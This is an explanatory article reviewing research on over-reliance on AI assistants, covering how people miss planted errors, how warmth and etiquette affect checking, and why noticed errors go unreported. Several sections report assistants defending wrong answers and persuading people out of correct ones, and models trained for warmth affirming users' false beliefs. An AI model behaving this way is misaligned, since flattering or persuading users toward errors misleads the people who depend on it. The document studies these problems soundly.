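Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people worked with a conversational assistant. Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. The researchers planted errors in the assistant's answers and instructed it to defend them.

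Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance in the summary and trip tasks as the share of planted errors that stayed in the participant's work. In the ranking task, they measured it as how much worse the participant did with the assistant than without it. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. They divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar stretches, and looked for groups associated with high or low over-reliance.

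On the trip task, people who over-relied heavily on the assistant pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those who over-relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. On the ranking task, people who over-relied heavily went back to the chat for each item, while the others read the answer once and ranked the items themselves. Those who over-relied less also tended to read the task carefully at the start. One of them asked the assistant about conditions on the moon and used the information to make their own ranking.

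Part of the link with copying comes from how the study measured over-reliance. A person who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and does not edit it has kept the error. The logs are therefore better evidence of how errors get into the finished work than of why people let them in. People could also have copied because of the time limit.

Only nine people, all in the ranking task, showed the behavior most relevant to the effect of dialogue. They paused, apparently in doubt, and then typed a question to the assistant, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" All nine had high over-reliance. One participant described discussing a disagreement with the assistant and wrote that "it convinced me".

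These participants had noticed that something might be wrong, which is often the hardest part of catching an error. They then raised their doubts with the assistant that had made the error, although a search engine was available. The assistant was instructed to defend its answers, so the result shows what can happen when an assistant defends a mistake but is little evidence of how often assistants do so. Everyone used the same kind of assistant, so the study also couldn't compare them with people who had the same doubts about a static text.

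### Asking the assistant to check itself

Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" does not verify its answer, but the reply may be informative. If the assistant is more likely to withdraw a wrong answer than a right one, a withdrawal is a reason to check further.

The conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded show how uneven this information can be. AI advisers gave up their position in 8% of the conversations in which they were defending a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they were defending a true one. A retreat was therefore a very strong sign of error. Standing firm meant almost nothing. If an adviser is equally likely to be right or wrong to begin with, the chance that it is wrong after it has stood firm is

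0.92 / (0.92 + 1.00), or about 48%

An ordinary assistant should retreat more often, since those models had instructions not to. The newer one, GPT-5, never gave way in 702 conversations.

Almost half of the retreats concerned one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half its ten-day size on day nine, and a model that had to argue for day five soon ran into contradictions. Questioning works best on errors like this one, which the assistant can discover by reasoning. Last year's revenue number contradicts nothing in the conversation, so an assistant that never read the right column can't find the mistake by thinking harder. It might find it if the analyst made it reopen the filing.

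Assistants can also withdraw answers that were right. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models wrongly backtracked when challenged, and cases in which models stuck to obvious errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Suppose an assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. When the worker asks whether it is sure, it withdraws 60 of the wrong answers and 135 of the right ones.

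| | Wrong at first | Right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 60 | 135 |
| Kept | 40 | 765 |

The self-check is useful here if the worker uses it to choose which answers to verify. Opening the source for the 195 withdrawn answers would catch 60% of the errors with about a fifth of the work of checking everything. But 40 errors remain among the answers that the assistant confirmed, and the worker may now be less inclined to check those. A worker who accepts every revised answer would do worse than one who never asked for a self-check. Even if all 60 revisions of wrong answers were correct, accuracy would fall from 90% to 82.5%, because the assistant would have replaced 135 right answers with wrong ones.

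Rephrasing a question can reveal more than asking for reassurance. In the car experiment, the same tool gave right or wrong answers depending on how people phrased the query, so someone who asked in two ways might have seen the answers conflict. Matching answers would prove little, since both could contain the same mistake.

### How much the exchange itself contributes

The gap between conversation and hint in the third experiment has two parts:

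conversation – hint = (static argument – hint) + (conversation – static argument)

Each term is the share of people who switch to the wrong answer, and "static argument" means the same reasons presented as fixed text. The left side is 25 percentage points. None of these studies measured the static argument. If 35% of participants had switched after reading it, the reasons would account for 18 of the 25 points and the exchange for 7. If only 20% had switched, the exchange would account for 22. Researchers could measure this by having some participants read the transcript of another person's conversation about the same question.

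On the first four questions, conversations with an AI moved people's confidence towards its answer by 23 points on average when they got no feedback. Hints moved it by 9 points, and conversations with other people by 13. The human advisers' arguments were mostly weaker than the AI's, and talking to them did little more than a hint did, which would suggest that most of the AI's advantage lay in what it said. However, the human advisers took part in a different experiment, with older participants who did get feedback, so the comparison is only rough evidence.

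Conversational form alone therefore has no well-established effect on the share of errors that workers catch. The best evidence for an effect is that people rated some false texts as more credible in a chat format, but those people could not reply. The effects were much larger in the car experiment and in the debates with AI advisers, but the car experiment involved no dialogue, and the debates combined dialogue with persuasive arguments. If an employer replaced a chat window with fixed answers but kept the same fluent explanations, workers might miss nearly as many errors.

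## How a warm, polite or humanlike manner affects checking

An assistant's manner can change while its advice stays the same. It could give the analyst the same wrong revenue number as a bare figure or with a compliment and an offer of more help, either in a chat window or on a printed page. A pleasant manner might make the analyst check less. It might also come with more errors, because developers can make a model friendlier by training it further, and that may change the content of its answers as well as their tone.

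### Patient and intrusive advice

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested whether a machine's manners matter even when it has no voice or face. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it sent text messages about which readings to examine, and the participant diagnosed the problem.

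The patient version of the aid gave a five-second warning before each message. It sent nothing if the participant was already examining the right readings, and waited for them to finish one check before suggesting the next. The intrusive version sent messages without warning, repeated instructions that participants were already following, and urged the next check too early. The advice was correct on six of ten malfunctions in one condition and eight in the other.

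Participants made more correct diagnoses with the patient aid than with the intrusive one, and they trusted it more. They did almost as well with a patient aid that was right 60% of the time as with an intrusive one that was right 80% of the time.

Interruptions alone may have disrupted people's checks. Parasuraman and Miller tried to rule this out with four more participants, who received general reminders instead of instructions about the current fault. Intrusive reminders did not significantly affect their diagnoses or trust, which suggests that nagging, rather than interruption itself, caused the harm. But a test with four people could easily miss a real effect.

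Like overall accuracy, the number of correct diagnoses combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can rise while the catch rate falls. The catch rate could just as well have risen here, since people who can finish a check are more likely to find that the advice is wrong.

### Better scores with rude feedback

A larger experiment found that users sometimes performed better when an automated aid had bad manners. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, analysed data from 204 students who each did one of two online tasks, matching either taxis with customers or friendly military units with enemy ones. They had ten seconds to find the closest pair on a map, with help from an aid that was right on 60% or 80% of trials. In some blocks of trials the aid ranked the pairs from best to worst, and in others it listed them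 in no order.

The students saw polite or rude feedback after each answer. Polite feedback praised them for right answers and apologised when they were wrong. Rude feedback only confirmed right answers and blamed students for wrong ones, for example by telling them they had cost the company the fare.

In the taxi task, students given rude feedback chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for those given polite feedback. In the military task, accuracy did not differ between the two groups. The analysis appears to have treated each student's four blocks of trials as independent observations, which would make the taxi result look more certain than it is.

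Guyton suggests that rude feedback may have kept students alert or made the task seem more important. But it also seems to have made them rely more on the aid. When the aid ranked the pairs, students given rude feedback reported relying on it more (59.8 against 53 on a scale from 10 to 100). They were also less confident that they could do the task without it. The rude messages criticised the student and not the aid, so this fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators used automation when they trusted it more than themselves.

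Catlab, a research group at Clemson University, published this research as *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality* (2024). The article reports that bad etiquette can increase automation bias and reliance. The extra reliance improved performance when the aid ranked the pairs and was right 80% of the time, so the students with better scores may have caught fewer of the aid's errors.

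The two experiments don't really contradict each other, because Parasuraman and Miller changed when the advice arrived, while Guyton changed how the system responded to mistakes. Neither tested advice written in a warm tone, which is more common with a conversational assistant.

### A warm chatbot and a neutral one

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) came closer to testing warmth by itself in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each came with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong.

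Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers after the researchers had the chatbot rewrite them with emotional words and emojis. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. All participants could ask the chatbot questions, click a button for a web search, or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

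| | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | +0.66 | 0.057 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | –0.29 | 0.35 |
| Chose the right answer, all questions | +0.18 | 0.23 |
| Opened any website that was not an AI tool | –0.59 | 0.50 |

The odds of agreeing are the chance that a person agrees divided by the chance that they don't, and the table gives changes in the natural logarithm of the odds. A change of 0.72 multiplies the odds by e^0.72, or about 2.05. If a person has a 50% chance of agreeing with a neutral chatbot's wrong answer, the odds are 1. Warmth raises them to 2.05, and the chance of agreeing becomes

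2.05 / (1 + 2.05), or about 67%

A 20% chance of agreeing would rise to 34%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 80% for someone who starts with a 50% chance.

Warmth may therefore make people accept more wrong answers, but the experiment found no significant change in the catch rate (the share of right answers when the chatbot was wrong).

Agreement can rise much more than the catch rate falls, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's answer could choose another wrong one. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer from a neutral chatbot. Fifty agree with it, 30 choose the right answer and 20 choose another wrong answer. With a warm chatbot, the numbers might be 67, 25 and 8. Agreement would rise from 50% to 67%, but the catch rate would fall only from 30% to 25%, a change that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

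Warmth may have made people somewhat more willing to accept any answer from the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth significantly increased agreement only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for right answers is almost the same size, so a general increase in agreement is a simpler explanation. It could also explain why overall accuracy hardly changed, since people would do worse when the chatbot was wrong and better when it was right.

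The statistical model adjusts for how confident participants were and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but they gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer. If warmth affected those ratings, the 0.72 may leave out part of warmth's effect.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked elsewhere. Most participants had firm habits. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open these sites. A friendly tone may have little effect on these habits, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

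If people agreed more but checked no less, warmth must have affected how they used the evidence they found. Yazan and colleagues suggest that it made them more likely to accept the chatbot's answer when sources conflicted. People may not notice this influence, since only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four of them saw it as a negative.

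The difference in tone was also modest. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth on average and the neutral one 4.78, which is already fairly warm. At least one of the "wrong" answers was also debatable. The chatbot said a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, the year Estonia established a legal basis for it, but the researchers counted only France's recognition in 2009. A participant could therefore have checked that answer properly and still agreed with it.

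### Models trained to be warm

In that experiment, the warm and neutral chatbots gave the same initial answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that warmth can also affect accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, used a model to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five language models on the result. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

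They then compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions rather than the average.

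According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a myth, whereas a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". A worker who skims that reply could easily miss that the idea is false.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models |
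|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's opinions. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, in which people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to keep a relationship pleasant.

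The warm models gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the gap. The models also had not become generally less capable. All five did about as well as before on mathematics problems, and four did about as well on a broad knowledge test. The smallest model was the exception, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

### Warmth or further training

Training a model on new material can damage it, whatever the material's tone. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this control for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o.

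Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this was the wrong comparison. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, either with warm rewrites of the replies or with the originals. The table averages their results over the three models for the tests that both papers used and scored by correct answers.

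| | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On average, training models on warm replies did no more damage than training them on the unchanged ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. When they trained models on examples closer to the tests, they found less damage, even with warm replies.

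This explanation does not easily account for the cold models, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones but mostly kept their accuracy. Model size may be one reason for the difference, because Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which may be easier to damage, while the cold control used larger ones. The cold replies were also concise and direct, which may have improved accuracy enough to hide some harm from the training. Training the larger models on unchanged replies would help separate these possibilities.

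Instructions give cleaner evidence because they change a model's tone without further training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised a Llama model's score on mathematics problems from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm instructions reduced accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than those from training.

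A warm tone can therefore reduce accuracy, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. The loss may also be avoidable, since GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when its instructions asked for warmth only in response to emotional messages and directness in response to factual ones. All of these models are older than the assistants most offices now use, which may respond differently.

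### Agreement with the worker's own mistakes

Workers make errors too, and an assistant can catch some of them. Suppose the analyst misremembers a company's growth rate and writes, "I think revenue grew 12%. Can you draft the paragraph?" An assistant with access to the filing might reply that the figure is 2%, but an agreeable one might write a fluent paragraph about 12% growth instead.

The analyst then loses a second check and may not realise it. The assistant's paragraph also looks like confirmation. How much its agreement is worth depends on how often it agrees with false statements. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the analyst's statements are right and the assistant agrees with 95% of those. If it agrees with 30% of the wrong ones, the chance that a statement is right once the assistant has agreed is

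(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30), or about 93%

If the assistant agrees with 60% of the wrong ones, the chance is 86%. If it agrees with everything, the chance stays at 80%, so the analyst has learned nothing from its agreement. An analyst who still treats agreement as strong evidence will see less reason to open the filing.

Once the assistant has repeated the 12%, the error is in its output too, and the analyst will find it especially hard to notice because it matches what they already believe. This differs from the debates described earlier, in which an AI talked people out of correct answers.

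The problem of assistants agreeing with workers' opinions arises only when workers reveal them. An analyst who asks "What was the revenue growth?" reveals no opinion. But office work often starts from a draft, a guess or a manager's preferred conclusion, any of which gives the assistant an opinion to agree with from the start.

It is less clear how much warmth adds to this. On a separate test of sycophancy, the three models that Shi and colleagues trained gave the agreeable answer about 95% of the time before that training, so warmth could raise the rate only slightly. Under every tone instruction the researchers tried, the Llama model still agreed at least 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini at least 89%. An assistant may therefore still agree too readily after an employer switches off its friendly style.

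### Humanlike agents after an error

A humanlike manner may also affect how people respond after they see an assistant fail. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an animated avatar or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when people were more uncertain. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in humanlike ways.

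Yazan and colleagues cite similar work by Cao and colleagues (2024), in which people were more forgiving of errors by chatbots that seemed more human.

Continuing to trust an assistant after an error is useful if the error was unusual, since a worker who abandons a good assistant after one mistake loses its help. But if the assistant has become less accurate, that trust delays the extra checking the error would otherwise prompt. These findings concern trust and forgiveness, which predict checking only loosely, so they don't show that humanlike agents make workers catch a smaller share of errors.

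People may also expect a machine to follow human conventions it wasn't built to follow. Parasuraman and Miller describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its satellite navigation antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide, and the display didn't make this change obvious.

Parasuraman and Miller point out that the officers would have expected a human navigator to tell them about the lost signal, so they took the lack of a warning to mean all was well. The ship's equipment had no humanlike manner. An assistant that writes like a considerate colleague could strengthen workers' expectation that it will mention problems, such as a filing it couldn't open. If it doesn't mention them, the worker may make an omission error. None of these experiments tested whether a humanlike manner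 has this effect.

### More errors and more misses

Warmth could increase both the number of errors an assistant makes and the share that workers miss. The number that get through is the product of the two, so modest increases in each can have a large combined effect.

In Illustration 3, which uses invented numbers, an office compares a neutral assistant with a warm one over 1,000 outputs.

| | Neutral assistant | Warm assistant |
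|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 16% |
| Miss rate | 50% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 96 |

The worker would miss 80 errors if only the error rate rose, and 60 if only the miss rate rose. With both increases, the worker misses almost twice the original 50, because there are more errors and the worker misses a larger share of them.

The first increase has better support than the second. The rise from 10% to 16% matches the average relative increase Ibrahim and colleagues measured, although Shi and colleagues would attribute much of it to further training. The rise from 50% to 60% is only a guess, since the one experiment that measured the catch rate with a warm chatbot found no significant change. The illustration also leaves out any benefit from workers accepting more correct answers.

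The effect also depends on how developers make the assistant warm. If they only add friendly phrases to finished answers, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the error rate stays at 10% and at most 60 errors get through. If they retrain the model or instruct it to be warm while it works out its answers, the error rate and the miss rate can both rise. An employer can measure the error rate without workers by giving both versions of the assistant the same questions, but measuring the miss rate requires planting errors in the answers that workers check.

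## Why errors that workers notice go unreported

A worker who catches an assistant's error usually fixes it and carries on. If an analyst corrects a wrong revenue number in a brief, the brief is right, but the assistant may still give the next analyst the same wrong number. Colleagues who see only corrected briefs may conclude that the assistant is very accurate. They get no more feedback than the students who kept following an AI adviser however often it had been wrong.

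As an invented example, suppose ten analysts ask for that number one after another, and each has a 70% chance of catching the error. If those who catch it tell nobody, an average of 10 × 0.30 = 3 wrong numbers get through. If the first analyst to catch it reports it and someone fixes the cause at once, only the analysts before the first catch let a wrong number through. The average is then

0.3 + 0.3² + … + 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.43

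The analysts check no better than before, so the gain comes entirely from a lower error rate. With a 20% chance of catching the error, the averages are 8 without a report and about 3.6 with one. Reporting lowers the error rate only if the error recurs and somebody can fix it. Many of an assistant's errors don't recur in the same form, but reporting them can still show which kinds of task need more checking.

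### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

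The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that pilots would not report to the body that could punish them. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA funding. The new system also offered strong protection from penalties, so it is hard to tell how much sending reports to NASA mattered by itself.

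Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA. Two analysts read each one within three days. NASA cuts off the strip with the reporter's name, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no record of who sent the report. Staff also remove identifying details from the story, so an airport becomes "ZZZ". If a report describes a hazard that needs action, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts.

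The protection from penalties has limits, which Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
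- the pilot filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

A pilot who reports an honest mistake therefore loses little, but deliberate violations can still be punished. Pilots also have motives other than protection, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA.

### Why report counts are not error rates

The reports are good at revealing hazards that nobody was looking for. Pilots over the California desert, for example, reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant. NASA issued an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

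But the FAA advises against using the reports to work out how common a hazard is or whether it is increasing. People choose whether to file them, and nobody investigates most of them. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

A count of reports depends on three quantities:

number of reports = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

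Suppose two offices each receive 100 wrong outputs from the same assistant. In the first office, workers notice 40 and report 2 of them. In the second, they notice 60 and report 30. A manager who treats these reports as a measure of error rates would conclude that the assistant makes fifteen times as many errors in the second office, although workers there are better at catching them. If the manager then criticises the second office, the easiest way for its workers to improve the figure is to stop reporting.

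### Hospital teams that recorded more errors

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, says investigators looked for errors in eight units over six months by reviewing patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit, and units with better-rated managers tended to have more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

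Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. The way the errors came to light supports her.

| | Correlation with manager's coaching | Correlation with manager's direction-setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors known only from voluntary reports | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Errors also found by reviewing charts | 0.31 | 0.41 |

If the better-led units had made more errors, the chart reviews should have shown the pattern as clearly as the voluntary reports did. The correlations in the second row were not statistically significant. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the detected error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

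Eight units is a small sample, and a direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with detected errors (0.55, not significant). The better units also intercepted more errors before they reached patients, so their staff may have been better at noticing errors. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors that came to light. Her later research developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that people can admit mistakes or raise concerns without being punished or humiliated.

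### What keeps hospital staff from reporting

Inspectors at the US health department found 299 cases of harm, not all of them preventable, among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The hospitals' own systems had missed about half of these cases, according to HHS OIG's 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. In many of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. Promising not to punish anyone would do little to address either reason.

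The same office had found in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of harm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. That figure covered only incident-reporting systems, while the newer 49% figure includes other kinds of surveillance, so the improvement doesn't show that staff have become more willing to report. Hospitals found most of the harm they recorded through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Of the 48 recorded events with enough information to tell, hospitals had investigated only 17.

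Staff often say they fear the consequences of reporting errors. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* (2023), 61% of 211 cancer-care staff agreed that they did not want to get into trouble, and 59% worried about legal action. About a third said the reporting system took too long, and a third said they never got feedback. A midwife quoted in *Beyond the report* (2026) had often recommended improvements in her incident reports but could not recall ever getting a response.

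The most common reason workers give for not reporting depends on how researchers ask. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026) studied 232 nurses who had failed to report contact with patients' blood or other fluids. When the nurses rated each reason separately, fear of being blamed or judged careless was among the strongest. When they had to choose the single most important reason, 32 chose a long or complicated process, 29 chose fear of blame, and 29 chose not knowing how or where to report. If an employer removed only the fear, many exposures would probably still go unreported.

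Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, give stronger evidence that people stay silent even when they have little to fear. They watched 26 nurses for 239 hours in total at nine hospitals, most chosen for their excellent nursing. They saw 28 errors and 166 problems, such as missing medicines or broken equipment. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit. For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to keep caring for the patient and told nobody who might prevent the problem from recurring.

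Nurses had not caused most of these problems, and reporting a missing supply carries less stigma than admitting a mistake. But they had little spare time, and the problems took up an average of 33 minutes of each nurse's eight-hour shift. Most of those interviewed also said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. Similarly, an analyst who notices a wrong revenue number from an AI assistant didn't cause the error and can fix it faster than explain it to anyone.

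### Private fixes and nowhere to report

Researchers have barely studied whether users of chat assistants report the errors they notice, so most explanations are inferred from evidence from hospitals or surveys of what workers say they do. Experiments have studied unclear blame, but they measured whom people held responsible and did not test reporting or live chat.

Surveys show that workers often fix AI output privately. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 people in the United States who use AI in large companies. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 58% said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output. In a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 US workers, described by its sponsor in Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload*, 57% of managers had fixed or redone work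 by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI. A manager who fixes a brief without telling its author leaves the author thinking that the assistant got it right. However, these figures cover all kinds of revision, and a worker who fixes an error may also report it.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) found that British general practitioners who use AI scribes also make frequent corrections. In an American pilot, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians had a survey form to rate the scribe's notes. They rated 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. The rated notes included some without errors, so this is not the share of errors the physicians reported. Still, the people best placed to judge the notes left most of them unrated.

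Hospitals have incident forms, but an analyst who notices that an assistant has misread a filing may have no obvious place to report it. The analyst may not know whether to tell a manager, the IT department or the supplier. Clicking the thumbs-down button in the chat window may let the supplier know that something was wrong, but it doesn't warn the analyst's colleagues.

A useful report also takes some effort. For healthcare AI, *From model failure to system harm* (2026) recommends recording the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did next and how serious the event was, among other details. An analyst who emails that "the AI got the revenue wrong" provides almost none of this. But a form that asked for all of it would be the kind that nurses say they have no time for. Software could fill in the version and attach the conversation automatically, so the analyst would only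 have to explain what was wrong.

### Concealed use and unclear blame

Some workers can't report an error without admitting that they used an AI they were not supposed to use. Estimates of how many workers secretly use AI vary widely. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a headline figure of two-thirds of office workers. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, found 16% in its survey of 2,400 executives and employees. These figures are too far apart for either to be considered reliable.

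HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees in Writer's survey had seen an AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. The survey directly covered reporting AI problems, but it did not measure how many noticed errors went unreported, and employees who felt unsafe may still have reported them.

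The FAA designed its limited protection for a similar problem, since a pilot who reports a hazard may have to admit breaking a rule. An employer could promise not to punish workers for unauthorised AI use they disclose while reporting an error, except in cases of deliberate harm. Whether this would lead office workers to report more errors is untested.

Workers may also stay silent because they don't know who will get the blame. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction in September 2026. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026).

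In an experiment within the survey, respondents read about a mistake in a safety procedure. When an AI had drafted the procedure, nobody had reviewed it and someone was seriously injured, 56% of respondents blamed company leaders or the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. The share who blamed leaders or the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between 56% and 49% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 56% and 39% probably isn't.

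Having a worker review an AI assistant's output may take some blame off the company. If some of that blame falls on the worker, they have a reason to keep quiet when they later find an error in a document they approved. Employers can hold workers accountable for how carefully they check without punishing them for the errors they report. Researchers have tried holding people accountable for careful checking in flight simulators.

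Giving an AI a name and a job can also change whom people hold responsible. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment with about 1,200 managers, published in July 2026 as *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. The managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. One group read that an AI tool had written the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a person had.

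Managers who thought they were checking an AI employee found 18% fewer errors, according to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* quotes a manager at an organisation with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by saying "Kevin made a mistake".

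A worker who feels less responsible for an error has less reason to follow it up, but may also find it less embarrassing to mention if everybody attributes it to Kevin. A friendly manner might also reduce reporting, since people in the research described earlier were more forgiving of errors by chatbots that seemed more human. That is a further inference, because people can forgive an error and still report it.

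### Over-reliance in the AI Incident Database

Some errors become public because nobody caught them in time. The AI Incident Database collects such cases, largely from news reports. For their paper on over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 incidents from the database, dated 2015 to 2025. The researchers counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. One of them then checked the labels. Over-reliance incidents increased as AI use spread, and made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade.

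The analysis covers every kind of AI, so it can't show how often users of chat assistants miss errors. It also leaves out errors that workers quietly correct, such as a wrong revenue number fixed by an analyst, and most uncaught errors that never make the news. A legal brief citing six invented cases is much more likely to be included, because a court and an opposing side read it. The rising number of incidents could reflect more over-reliance, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The share of incidents involving over-reliance can't serve as an error rate either, because it compares over-reliance with other published failures, not with the number of times people used AI.

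### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on over-reliance and reporting for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to make effective human oversight possible. This includes enabling the people who oversee a system to stay aware of possible automation bias.

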